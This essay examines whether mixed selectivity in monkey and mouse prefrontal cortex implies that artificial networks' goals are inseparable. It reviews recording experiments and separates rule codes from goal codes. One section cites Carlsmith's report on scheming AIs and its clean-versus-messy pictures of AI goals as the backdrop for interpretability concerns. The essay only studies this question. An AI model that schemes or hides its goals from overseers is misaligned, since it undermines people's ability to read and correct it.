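# Does mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex tell us how artificial networks hold goals?

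## What is mixed selectivity, and what is it taken to show about goals?

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It takes part in following rules, holding information in mind and choosing actions. Much of what neuroscientists know about its individual cells comes from recordings in monkeys. An experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the tissue until it picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single neuron, and counts them while the animal does a task. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. The experimenter then works out which features of the task affect that rate, such as the picture on the screen, the rule in force or the movement the animal is preparing.

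Some neurons track a single feature of a task, but many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of features. One might fire for a certain picture only when it comes second in a sequence, and only under one of two sets of instructions. This is called mixed selectivity. The idea met resistance at first. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge". They now regard single-feature neurons as the exception in most of the cortex, common mainly at its edges, where sensory signals come in and motor commands go out.

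Some people reason that if the part of the brain that keeps us on task does so with neurons that each respond to many different things, an artificial neural network may also hold its goals in a form that is spread out and tangled up with the rest of its processing. That would matter to anyone who hopes to find a network's goal, read it and change it. The inference has several steps, and we first need to be clear about what "mixed" means.

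### Two variables, four conditions

Tye and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on a companion's breath and later comes across one of the two fruits. Smelling a food on a companion's breath is evidence that the food is safe, so the mouse should eat the fruit if it matches the smell and leave it alone otherwise. The context, C, is the smell on the breath, and the stimulus, S, is the fruit. Each is 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry, which gives four conditions.

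Three hypothetical neurons each have a firing rate between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum. Neuron 1 follows C and neuron 2 follows S. Both have pure selectivity, meaning that each one's firing depends on only one task variable. Neuron 3 has mixed selectivity, because its firing depends on both variables, and it comes in two versions. In the linear version, its rate is 1 − (S + C)/2, a weighted sum of S and C plus a constant. In the nonlinear version, its rate is 1 − S·C, which no such sum can reproduce, because the effect of the fruit depends on the breath. With banana breath the fruit has no effect on the rate, and with strawberry breath it switches the rate between 0 and 1.

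| Breath (C) | Fruit (S) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3, linear | Neuron 3, nonlinear | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The mouse needs another neuron to distinguish mismatches from matches. A mismatch occurs when exactly one of C and S equals 1, so detecting one means computing exclusive or (XOR). Suppose this neuron multiplies each incoming rate by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. It is then a linear decoder, which researchers fit to recordings to test what information a downstream cell could extract from a population of neurons.

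No weighted sum of the rates of neurons 1 and 2 and the linear version of neuron 3 can be used to detect a mismatch. Any such sum has the form aC + bS + k, for some numbers a, b and k. Its values in the two mismatch conditions add up to a + b + 2k, and so do its values in the two match conditions. Detecting a mismatch would require both mismatch values to lie above the threshold and both match values below it, which is impossible if the two totals are equal. With the nonlinear version of neuron 3, a suitable sum exists. Neuron 1 plus neuron 2 plus twice neuron 3 gives 2, 3, 3 and 2 down the table, so a threshold of 2.5 separates mismatches from matches.

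Geometrically, each condition is a point whose three coordinates are the three firing rates. With pure or linear mixed neurons, the four points lie on a plane. With the nonlinear neuron, one point moves off the plane and the four form a tetrahedron. The dimensionality of the population is the number of independent directions in which its activity varies across conditions. It is two for the plane and three for the tetrahedron, which is the most that four points can span. A linear decoder divides this space with a flat cut. It can separate the corners of a tetrahedron into any two groups, but when the points lie on a plane, it cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other, which XOR requires.

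Because recordings are noisy, researchers can't simply count directions. They often measure shattering dimensionality instead, which *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) defines as the average performance of a linear decoder over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. The mouse's four conditions allow three such divisions: by breath, by fruit, and by match against mismatch. On the flat sheet, the best linear decoder gets every condition right for the first two divisions and three out of four for the last, for an average of about 92%. On the tetrahedron, it averages 100%. The gap is small because there are only four conditions. Eight conditions allow 35 equal divisions, and as the number of conditions grows, a low-dimensional code becomes unable to support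 most of the divisions.

Nonlinear mixing produces high dimensionality only if responses differ from cell to cell. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) point out in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that if every neuron in a population mixed the variables in the same way, adding more neurons would add no dimensions. They also warn that the label "mixed" depends on which variables the experimenter picked. A neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward counts as mixed, but the same neuron might have pure selectivity for the value of an action. Dimensionality does not depend on how the experimenter labels the variables, because it is determined by where the points representing population activity lie.

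High dimensionality also has drawbacks. If the code is linear, a decoder that has learned to tell the fruits apart under banana breath will also work under strawberry breath, because the fruit shifts the population's activity in the same direction both times. Nonlinear mixing breaks that regularity, and it can make the code more sensitive to noise. The number of neurons also limits how much any brain can mix. With V binary variables there are 2 to the power V conditions, and a population needs about that many neurons to reach the maximum dimensionality. For 20 variables that is roughly a million neurons, but if the variables fall into two tasks of ten each and never need to be combined across tasks, about 2,000 are enough. Tye and colleagues, who are leading proponents of mixed selectivity, conclude that the brain must select which variables mix at a given moment, and they propose that it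 does so through brain rhythms and chemical signals.

### What the monkeys' neurons showed

A rough calculation gives one reason to expect mixing in prefrontal cortex. According to Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), training a monkey on one demanding task engages around 40% of the prefrontal neurons that an electrode encounters. If each of these neurons were permanently dedicated to that task, the monkey would have no prefrontal neurons left for new tasks after learning two or three.

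The best-known direct evidence comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They reanalysed recordings that two of them, Melissa Warden and Earl Miller, had made from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey grasped a bar, fixed its gaze on a screen, and saw two different objects in turn, each followed by a short delay. It had to remember both objects and their order for one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it saw a second sequence and had to release the bar if this matched the first, or hold on until a matching one came. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, so the monkey could know which one was coming.

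The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and there were two tasks, recognition and recall, which makes 24 conditions. Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded when a particular object came first, and responded more strongly in recognition blocks. Another preferred either of two objects as the second item, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object.

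Rigotti and colleagues first asked whether the population carries information that testing neurons one at a time would miss. They added noise to the data so that each neuron's average rate was the same for recognition and recall trials, but the differences between individual conditions remained. A linear decoder reading the whole population could still distinguish the two tasks, even though no single neuron did by the usual test. The decoder's accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial as the monkey had more to remember. They found the same when decoding the identity of each object.

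They then measured dimensionality by counting. There are 2 to the power 24, or about 16.8 million, ways of assigning a yes or a no to each of the 24 conditions. They estimated how many of these assignments a linear decoder could carry out on trials it had not been fitted to, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The maximum is the number of conditions, which is one more than the number of directions the points can span. In the delay after the first object, when only eight conditions were possible, the estimate reached eight. In the delay after the second object, it reached the full 24. For a simulated population of neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, it stayed below eight. That is still more than three, the number of task variables, because a variable with four values takes up more than one direction.

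Part of this is extrapolation. Rigotti and colleagues combined trials from different sessions because the neurons were not all recorded at the same time. For populations larger than 237, they also generated artificial neurons by shuffling the object labels on real ones. They checked that the shuffling created no spurious dimensions, but a few hundred cells are still a small sample of prefrontal cortex. They also ruled out a code in which each neuron responds to only one of the 24 conditions. Such a code would also be high-dimensional, but the real neurons responded to too many conditions to fit it.

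The best-known result comes from comparing correct trials with error trials. The monkeys made enough errors for this analysis only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and 121 neurons had enough error trials. The dimensionality of the neural activity was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects just as accurately from the error trials, so the neurons, at least, still carried that information. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear part of every neuron's response, but remained when they subtracted the linear part instead.

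This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing accompanies correct performance, but weaker evidence that it causes it, because Rigotti and colleagues did not disrupt the mixing to see whether errors followed. They suggest that influences from outside the task may have disrupted it on error trials, and they show in theory that nonlinear neurons are more vulnerable to such influences than pure ones. A lapse of attention, for example, could in principle cause both the error and the disrupted mixing. A later experiment found a similar pattern in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, in mice that had to combine two cues, in XOR fashion, to know which way to turn for a reward. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. This makes it less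 likely that the first result was a fluke of one dataset, but it is also a correlation.

### From cortex to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks describe a similar-looking phenomenon in different terms. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. AISafety.info uses the standard example of a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once, because overlapping features then seldom interfere. Superposition can produce polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show with a two-unit case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If each unit starts with one feature and the code is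 rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and so don't overlap. Superposition also differs from what Rigotti and colleagues measured, because it fits many features into few dimensions, whereas the monkeys' neurons spread three task variables over as many dimensions as the task allowed.

For AI safety, it matters whether a network's goal is a separate thing inside it. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts two pictures. In the "clean" picture, a system has a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, which holds its knowledge and its ability to plan. If the contents of the slot change, the same engine immediately pursues the new goal. In the "messy" picture, goal-directed behaviour comes out of a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities. A small adjustment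 in training could not simply swap one goal for another in a messy system, because habits and patterns of attention would have to change too.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend something close to the messy picture in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay of 2024 on the AI Optimists blog. Their case rests on cost. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and training a whole network for one job usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. The argument from the brain is a different route to a similar place. Written out, it goes like this:

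1. Prefrontal cortex codes goals.
2. Its code is mixed: the neurons that carry goals also carry stimuli, rules and movements.
3. Brains pursue goals well without a separate goal module.
4. Artificial networks resemble cortex in the relevant way.
5. So the goals of artificial networks need not be separable from the rest of their processing.

The idea that prefrontal cortex codes goals has been close to textbook doctrine since Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed, in *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function* (2001), that its patterns of activity "represent goals and the means to achieve them" and bias the rest of the brain accordingly. But in discussions of AI alignment, "goal" often means something more demanding, an internal standard or represented outcome that selects actions across many situations and persists when instructions and means change. If the recorded neurons carry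 only the current rule or context, they don't code goals in this sense. In the memory task, the monkey switched between recognition and recall, but whatever it was working for presumably stayed the same throughout, so the recordings can't show how neurons code it.

The claim that the code is mixed could fail in two ways. First, prefrontal neurons might fall into specialised groups after all, or become more specialised with practice. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, report that the dimensionality of the code falls as monkeys learn a task. Second, every neuron might be mixed while the population still keeps its variables separate. A subspace is a set of directions in activity space, and it can involve every neuron while carrying only one kind of information, as in the rotated two-unit code. If goals have their own subspace,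 they are separable from other variables even though the neurons are mixed.

Carlsmith's view of people gives some support to the third premise, that brains manage without a goal module. He thinks much of human life runs on local habits and impulses, like reaching for a cookie because the jar is there. Beren Millidge goes further in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a post he calls speculative, and describes human values as webs of association that the cortex learns, mostly through language. Yet Carlsmith also notes that a person can take on an arbitrary new task and reason about how to do it, which looks rather like a reusable engine. The premise is also false if the brain has a goal module outside the cortex, where electrodes in prefrontal cortex would not detect it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, divides the brain into a part that learns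 from experience and a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem". *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes his view that the steering subsystem sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what the other part learns.

Single units in artificial networks do resemble neurons in cortex in having mixed selectivity. An artificial unit sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and Tye and colleagues remark that mixed selectivity is then almost unavoidable if the inputs carry different signals. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network that learned to judge either the colour or the motion of a display depending on a cue, and reports that about 22% of its units responded to both the task rule and the sensory stimulus. But a property that arises so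 easily may have little to do with goals. An image classifier also has mixed units, and it has no meaningful goals. The comparison with cortex also fails if the two systems mix signals for different reasons. Tye and colleagues suggest that a highly varied code is useful when neurons have little information about which task they are meant to support. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, sends each unit an error signal tailored to it, so a trained network may need only the few mixtures that its task requires.

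Even if all four premises hold, they show only that goals need not be separable. That is a claim about what is possible, and a single working example, the brain, would be enough to establish it. People who cite the brain often seem to want a stronger conclusion, that the goals of artificial networks probably will be inseparable, or that looking for a separable goal is a waste of time. For that, the resemblance in premise 4 would have to include whatever made the brain's goals inseparable, not only how its neurons respond.

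## Is a neural code for a task rule a code for a goal?

The argument from the brain assumes that prefrontal cortex codes goals. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which some neurons change their firing when an animal switches between rules or tasks. These neurons clearly carry information about what the animal is doing. Whether they code a goal depends on what else changed along with the rule, and in the most careful experiments almost nothing else changed.

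### Two rules, one reward

Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, trained two monkeys to compare pictures. On each trial, the monkey grasped a lever and saw a sample picture for 0.8 seconds, then a test picture after a 1.5-second delay. It had to let go of the lever if the two pictures were the same under the match rule, or if they were different under the nonmatch rule. Otherwise it had to hold on until a third picture appeared, and then let go. The monkey got a drop of juice for a correct response. A brief cue at the start of the sample indicated the rule, which varied at random from trial to trial.

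Suppose the monkey is thirsty, as it has to be for the juice to work as a reward. An experimenter who records from its brain during this task might find neurons that code any of five things:

| What a neuron may code | In the matching task | Does it vary between trials? |
|---|---|---|
| A stimulus | The sample picture | Yes |
| A context cue | The signal that indicates the rule | Yes |
| A rule linking stimuli to responses | "Let go if same" or "let go if different" | Yes |
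| An expected outcome | Juice for a correct response | No |
| The worth of that outcome to the animal | How much the monkey wants juice right now | Only slowly, as it drinks |

Wallis and colleagues designed the task to separate the first three. They used four new pictures each day and gave each rule two cues from different senses. For one monkey, a low tone or a drop of juice meant "match", while a high tone or no juice meant "nonmatch". A neuron that responded to the low tone but not to the juice would be coding a cue, whereas one that responded the same way to both, and differently to the other two cues, would be coding the rule.

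Of the 492 prefrontal neurons recorded, 41% fired differently under the two rules, regardless of the cue or the picture. One of these fired about 25 times a second during the delay under the match rule and 13 times under the nonmatch rule. Another 34% responded to a combination of cue and rule, typically responding most strongly to one cue, and 14% coded for the picture. The monkeys had also learned something more general than a list of responses, because they applied the rule correctly on 70% of trials when they saw a picture for the first time, where guessing would give 50%. Wallis told MIT News that the team had not expected so many neurons to code mainly for the rules.

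Wallis and colleagues point out that after the cue, the monkey expected the same reward in every condition. Its error rates under the two rules differed by only 0.1 percentage points and its reaction times by 7 milliseconds, so neither rule offered a better chance of juice. This makes the experiment good evidence for a rule code, because a neuron that fired more on match trials could not just have been responding to a more likely reward. But the experiment can't show how neurons code what the monkey is working for, because the monkey was working for juice on both match and nonmatch trials.

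The use of juice as a cue also shows why we can't classify a neural response by the object that triggers it. A drop of juice indicated the match rule at the start of a trial and was the monkey's reward at the end. A neuron that responds to juice might be coding a taste, a cue or a reward, and we can distinguish these possibilities only by comparing suitable conditions.

Rule codes are also common outside prefrontal cortex. Muhammad, Wallis and Miller (2006), in *A Comparison of Abstract Rules in the Prefrontal Cortex*, compared four brain areas using the same task. In premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, 48% of the recorded neurons coded the rule, compared with 41% in prefrontal cortex, 26% in the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that is involved in learning actions) and 12% in inferior temporal cortex (which helps to recognise objects). The rule signal was also stronger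 in premotor cortex than in prefrontal cortex and tended to appear earlier. If a rule code were enough to show that an area holds the animal's goals, these results would support that conclusion for premotor cortex at least as strongly as for prefrontal cortex. A more natural reading, which Muhammad and colleagues suggest, is that premotor cortex is closer to where the brain stores heavily practised rules.

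### What makes an action goal-directed?

Psychologists who study animal learning have a stricter test, which owes much to Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Their 1994 paper, *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, examined how states such as hunger and thirst control what animals do to obtain rewards. To count as goal-directed, an action must depend on the animal's belief that the action causes the outcome, and on the outcome's current value to the animal. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes how experimenters can test both criteria in the same animals.

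A rat that presses a lever for food doesn't necessarily meet either criterion. The sight of the lever may have come to trigger pressing without any thought of food. Experimenters test for the causal belief with contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains this method with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter starts to deliver pellets whether or not the rat presses. Pressing no longer affects how much food arrives, and a rat that has learned this presses less.

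The test of current value is called outcome devaluation. A typical version, which *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes, goes like this:

1. The rat learns two actions that produce different foods. One might produce grain pellets and the other sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenter puts the rat in a separate cage for an hour with 15 grams of one of the foods. The rat eats until it has had enough of that food in particular.
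3. The rat goes straight back to the original cage for ten minutes. Both actions are available, but neither produces any food.
4. The experimenter then offers both foods freely for ten minutes and measures how much the rat eats of each, to check that it really has gone off the first.

The experimenters then repeat the whole test with the other food. If the rat cuts back on the action that used to produce the unwanted food, it must have combined its memory of which action leads to which food with its current appetite for that food. The test uses two actions because a rat that was merely full or tired would slow down on both. The experimenters withhold the food because a rat that received it could learn during the test that one of the actions was no longer worth the effort.

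Rats often pass the devaluation test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, three groups of rats with different drug treatments all pressed less for the devalued food during the first five minutes of the test. But the result depends on how much training the animal has had. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for food and then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea. Animals with moderate training pressed less when they returned to the lever. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains that after much longer training, devaluation no longer affects responding. The animal keeps pressing for food it has learned to dislike, and psychologists call this a habit.

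Two rats might press the same lever in the same box, one to get the food and the other out of habit. A neuron that codes "in this box, press the lever" could fire identically in both, so finding such a neuron would not tell us which rat had a goal. The monkeys that Wallis and colleagues recorded had mastered their task and were completing about 1,000 trials a day. They switched flexibly between rules, but this doesn't rule out habit, because a habit can also depend on a cue. The experiment did not include devaluation, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the monkeys still matched pictures to get the juice.

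A modified version of the task could separate all five things. The experimenter could reward some trials with apple juice and others with grape juice, signal which juice to expect, and use both juices under both rules. The monkey would then drink apple juice until it lost interest, and the experimenter would record again. A neuron that codes the match rule should fire as before. One that codes the expected outcome should still distinguish apple trials from grape trials. One that codes the outcome's value should change its firing on apple trials under either rule.

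### Knowing what is valued and caring about it

In a devaluation test, psychologists change the value of an outcome and check whether an animal's actions change. A rat that passes has a represented outcome that guides its choice between two actions in one box. This is part of what "goal" means in alignment, but the alignment sense also requires the goal to stay the same while the instructions and the available means change. Passing the test doesn't show that the outcome would guide the rat in many other situations.

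Devaluation also illustrates the difference between knowing how to get an outcome and wanting it. A rat that has eaten its fill of grain presumably still knows which action produces grain, and the test relies on this, but the rat is no longer motivated to get any. One individual can also know what another values without valuing it, as when a shopkeeper knows exactly which sweets a customer likes but dislikes them herself. So if a linear decoder can read from a brain or an artificial network which outcome would count as good in the present situation, it may have found only knowledge of what is valued, without any motivation to pursue it.

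An experiment on people shows how hard it can be to tell a code for a task rule from a code for a goal. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 volunteers to imagine that they had crash-landed on a desert island. To escape, they had to either light a fire to alert a rescue team or keep a boat anchored until morning. On the first day, the volunteers rated 120 items on how useful they were for each purpose and estimated their monetary value. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. On the second day, they imagined using the items while in a brain scanner, and sometimes chose between two of them.

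The volunteers chose items according to their usefulness for the current purpose, and price made no detectable difference. During choices, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, increased with how much more useful the chosen item was for that purpose than the rejected one. It did not follow the items' usefulness for the other purpose, or their price. When the volunteers only imagined using an item, patterns of activity in several prefrontal areas were more alike for items that were similarly useful for the current purpose.

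This goes further than a rule code, because the activity depends on how well an object serves an outcome. It is good evidence that human prefrontal cortex takes part in working out what would help achieve a given goal. But none of the volunteers was actually stranded or needed a fire. The experimenters supplied both goals and switched repeatedly between them, and the volunteers could presumably have judged usefulness for goals they would never adopt in real life. The experiment did not vary the volunteers' own goals, which may have been to do well in the experiment or get home on time. A network that can estimate how useful an object would be for someone else's purpose might likewise show activity that tracks usefulness without having that purpose.

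### Task identity in the frontal eye field

More recently, researchers have studied neural codes for whole tasks, not just pairs of rules. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from two macaques in the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct gaze and attention. They treat this area as part of prefrontal cortex, though others place it just outside, and some researchers think much of its activity has more to do with preparing eye movements than with abstract thought.

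The monkeys performed three tasks in separate blocks within each session. In two of them, they kept their eyes on the centre of a screen, waited for one of four grey squares to brighten, then released a bar. A green cue indicated which square to watch. These two attention tasks differed only in the position and size of the cue, which appeared either on the square or near the centre of the screen, pointing towards the square. In the third task, the monkeys saw a brief flash, remembered its location, and later moved their eyes there. They then released the bar when a stimulus at that location changed colour. The monkeys received liquid rewards in all three tasks.

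Mouille and colleagues recorded from 48 electrode contacts at once over 12 sessions, for a total of 576 channels. Activity differed only between tasks in 32% of channels, only between screen positions in 6%, and between both in 60%. That 60% consisted of 38% in which the effects of task and position simply added up and 22% in which the effect of one depended on the other. A channel usually picks up several neurons, so it could look mixed even if each neuron coded a single variable. Mouille and colleagues therefore also isolated 58 single neurons that they could follow through a whole session, and repeated many of the analyses on them.

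They then looked for directions in activity space along which the population varied with one variable at a time. In the fifth of a second before the cue, when the monkey knew which task it was doing but not yet where to attend, the task accounted for 90% of the variance in average activity. One direction separated the memory task from the two attention tasks, and another, nearly at a right angle to it, separated the attention tasks from each other. Later, while the monkey waited, position accounted for 52% of the variance, the task for 26% and their interaction for 20%. The main directions for task and position were also nearly at right angles to each other, even though most channels contributed to both.

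This is strong evidence that the frontal eye field carries information about which task the monkey is doing. Of the five things listed above, this is mainly a code for rules: which events to watch for, what to remember and how to respond. It was present before the cue appeared, so it can't be a response to the cue in that trial. But Mouille and colleagues did not vary the type or amount of reward independently of the task, so the experiment was not set up to find a code for an outcome or its worth.

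Differences in how much the monkeys valued the tasks could also have affected the results by accident. The memory task always came last, because the monkeys strongly preferred it and refused to go back to the attention tasks afterwards. Unlike the other tasks, it also required an eye movement. The direction that separates it from the attention tasks could therefore reflect the monkeys' preference or the type of response, as well as the task itself. Mouille and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the response. They also checked for an effect of order and found that activity along this direction did not differ between the first and second tasks of a session. This makes a steady decline in thirst an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the monkeys' preference.

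The two attention tasks are a cleaner comparison because their order varied and they used the same response, but they were not equally rewarding. One monkey succeeded on 92% of trials when the cue appeared on the square and 78% when it appeared near the centre, and the other on 87% and 60%. Each monkey could have learned that one task was more likely to earn a reward. Wallis and colleagues had avoided this problem by using two rules of almost exactly equal difficulty. To test whether the signal in the frontal eye field is purely about the task, experimenters could match the success rates, or vary the reward for the same task and see whether the signal changed.

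### Could a rule be a subgoal?

Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen would reject such a sharp distinction between rules and goals. In *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function*, they propose that patterns of prefrontal activity bias the pathways elsewhere in the brain that turn sensations into movements. They compare prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who determines which track the trains take but doesn't pull them. The standard illustration is the Stroop task, in which people might see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the ink colour. People have more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so the pathway that leads to "green" is stronger. In a simple network model of the task, a unit that stands for colour naming sends extra input to the colour pathway, which lets the network respond "red" even though that pathway is weaker.

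In Miller and Cohen's theory, the same sort of activity can count as a rule or a goal depending on what it biases. Activity that affects the processing of sensations is an attentional template, activity that favours particular courses of action is a rule, and activity that favours their intended outcomes is a goal. Freund and Braver (2023), in *Neurocomputational Models of Task Representation*, review the evidence for the theory and draw from it the broad prediction that if prefrontal cortex represents internal goals, its activity must reflect whatever context the subject is using, such as a rule or a strategy. The rule neurons confirm that prediction. But by this standard almost any information that a task requires would count as evidence for a goal, including information that Miller and Cohen would classify as a rule.

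A better defence of the theory is that a rule is a subgoal. The match rule isn't tied to any particular picture or movement. It determines when the monkey should let go of the lever and when it should hold on, it applies to pictures the monkey has never seen, and it remains active through a delay. That sounds a lot like an internal standard that selects actions. Most human goals are also subordinate to others. A chess player trying to control the centre of the board has a goal, even though she wants that control only in order to win. And thirst alone doesn't determine what the monkey should do with the lever, so it needs the rule to turn its desire for juice into a way of getting it.

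Prefrontal cortex also seems to matter for goals in the psychologists' stricter sense. *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* reports that sensitivity to outcome devaluation depends on prefrontal cortex and on the part of the striatum involved in learning associations. Miller and Cohen cite recordings in which prefrontal neurons fired more when the animal expected a larger or more desirable reward. So it would be wrong to conclude that prefrontal cortex codes only rules. But the devaluation result doesn't show how prefrontal cortex codes an outcome's worth, or whether the neurons that mix rules with pictures also code that worth. Miller and Cohen think it unlikely that prefrontal cortex keeps different kinds of information in separate modules. If they are right, outcomes and their worth should be mixed with the other information, but an experiment that holds both constant can't test this.

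Calling the rule a subgoal is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. A subgoal is something one pursues for the sake of something else. In the matching task, the monkey keeps the match rule in mind for a little over two seconds, and on the next trial it may have to do the opposite, but its reason for following either rule stays the same. If rules are subgoals, the recordings show that prefrontal neurons mix information about subgoals with other information, and the parallel conclusion for an artificial network would concern how it represents its current task. Extending this conclusion to goals that persist across tasks would require evidence that the brain holds those goals in the same way.

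Miller and Cohen recognised part of this gap. They left open whether their proposed system could support "subgoaling", which means updating one representation, such as the next chess move, while preserving another, such as the strategy. They mention models in which subgoaling depends on interactions with the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum. The ability to keep a strategy while changing the move is what distinguishes a lasting goal from the latest instruction, so the theory as they stated it in 2001 doesn't explain how a brain has goals in the alignment sense.

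Outcome devaluation is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no higher level to explain and that a lasting goal is only a large collection of rules. When a rat is sated on grain, grain is worth less to it, so it performs the action that produces grain less often. It does this even though it has never performed that action while sated on grain and has had no chance to learn a rule for that situation.

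One of Miller and Cohen's own examples supports the same conclusion. You are walking to work when you notice a $20 bill on the ground and bend down to pick it up. In their terms, you have updated your current goal. But if you had no use for money, you would probably have left the bill there, and you might not have been going to work either. Your interest in money helps explain both actions, and it didn't change when you saw the bill.

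## How mixed is prefrontal coding, and does learning change it?

The argument from the brain also assumes that the prefrontal code is mixed, which could mean that its neurons are mixed or that its subspaces are. Subspaces are mixed if different variables move the population's activity in the same directions, so that a linear decoder can't read one variable without picking up the others. The argument depends on mixed subspaces, because a goal with its own subspace would be separable, but most of the evidence is about neurons.

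### Looking for groups of neurons

Neurons with mixed selectivity can still fall into distinct groups. Suppose half the neurons in a region respond to both the brightness of a picture and the animal's choice, and the other half respond to both reward and licking. Every neuron is mixed, but the code is categorical because the two groups have different response patterns. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with category-free mixed selectivity, in which neurons form no such groups.

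In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024; revised version in *Nature*, 2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of neurons across the mouse cortex. They used public recordings of about 14,000 neurons in 43 regions from the International Brain Laboratory. On each trial, a picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse got water if it turned a wheel to bring the picture to the centre. The picture appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mouse could learn where to expect it.

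The test for groups had four steps:

1. Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the picture, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Each neuron then became a point in an eight-dimensional space.
2. For each region, they used a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide the points into clusters. They calculated a silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance from the members of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster.
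3. They generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud, which has no groups by design. The cloud had the same average, the same spread in every direction and the same number of neurons as the real data. They clustered and scored many such populations in the same way.
4. They counted a region as categorical only if its real neurons scored significantly higher than the artificial ones.

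The artificial neurons are needed because k-means divides any cloud of points into clusters, even one without gaps. In the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate, a prefrontal area, the artificial neurons scored as well as the real ones, even though the real neurons seemed to form two groups, one that followed the whiskers and one that followed a combination of side and choice.

Only three regions passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Of the five groups in the primary visual area, two seemed to follow the block, two seemed to follow the whiskers, and the fifth followed a combination of side, contrast and choice. Across the cortex, the evidence for groups weakened from sensory areas towards cognitive ones.

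The test does seem able to find groups when they exist. Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions involved in touch and movement, none of which had shown groups on its own. The combined population clearly had them, presumably because the regions specialise in different things. Pooling prefrontal regions made no such difference. In the Zuckerman Institute's press release on the Nature paper, titled *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares the cortex to a map of voters' opinions, which has clear clusters from a distance but a mix of opinions close up. His colleague Stefano Fusi says in the release that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions".

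Posani and colleagues also measured how many distinctions a linear decoder could draw from each region's activity. They reduced four of the variables to two values each, which gives 16 conditions that can be split into two equal groups in many ways. They defined shattering dimensionality as the share of these splits that a decoder gets right at least 65% of the time, whereas Fascianelli and colleagues had averaged the accuracy over all splits. The share was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region.

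These results don't mean that every region keeps track of every task variable. The 65% threshold is fairly low, since guessing would be right half the time. Before measuring, Posani and colleagues also merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart. A region that registered only the side of the picture would be left with two conditions and only one way to divide them, so it would get a perfect score. The number of conditions left after merging is more informative. It ranged from 5 in one somatosensory region to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. It tended to be higher in more cognitive regions, which suggests that they combine more of the task's variables.

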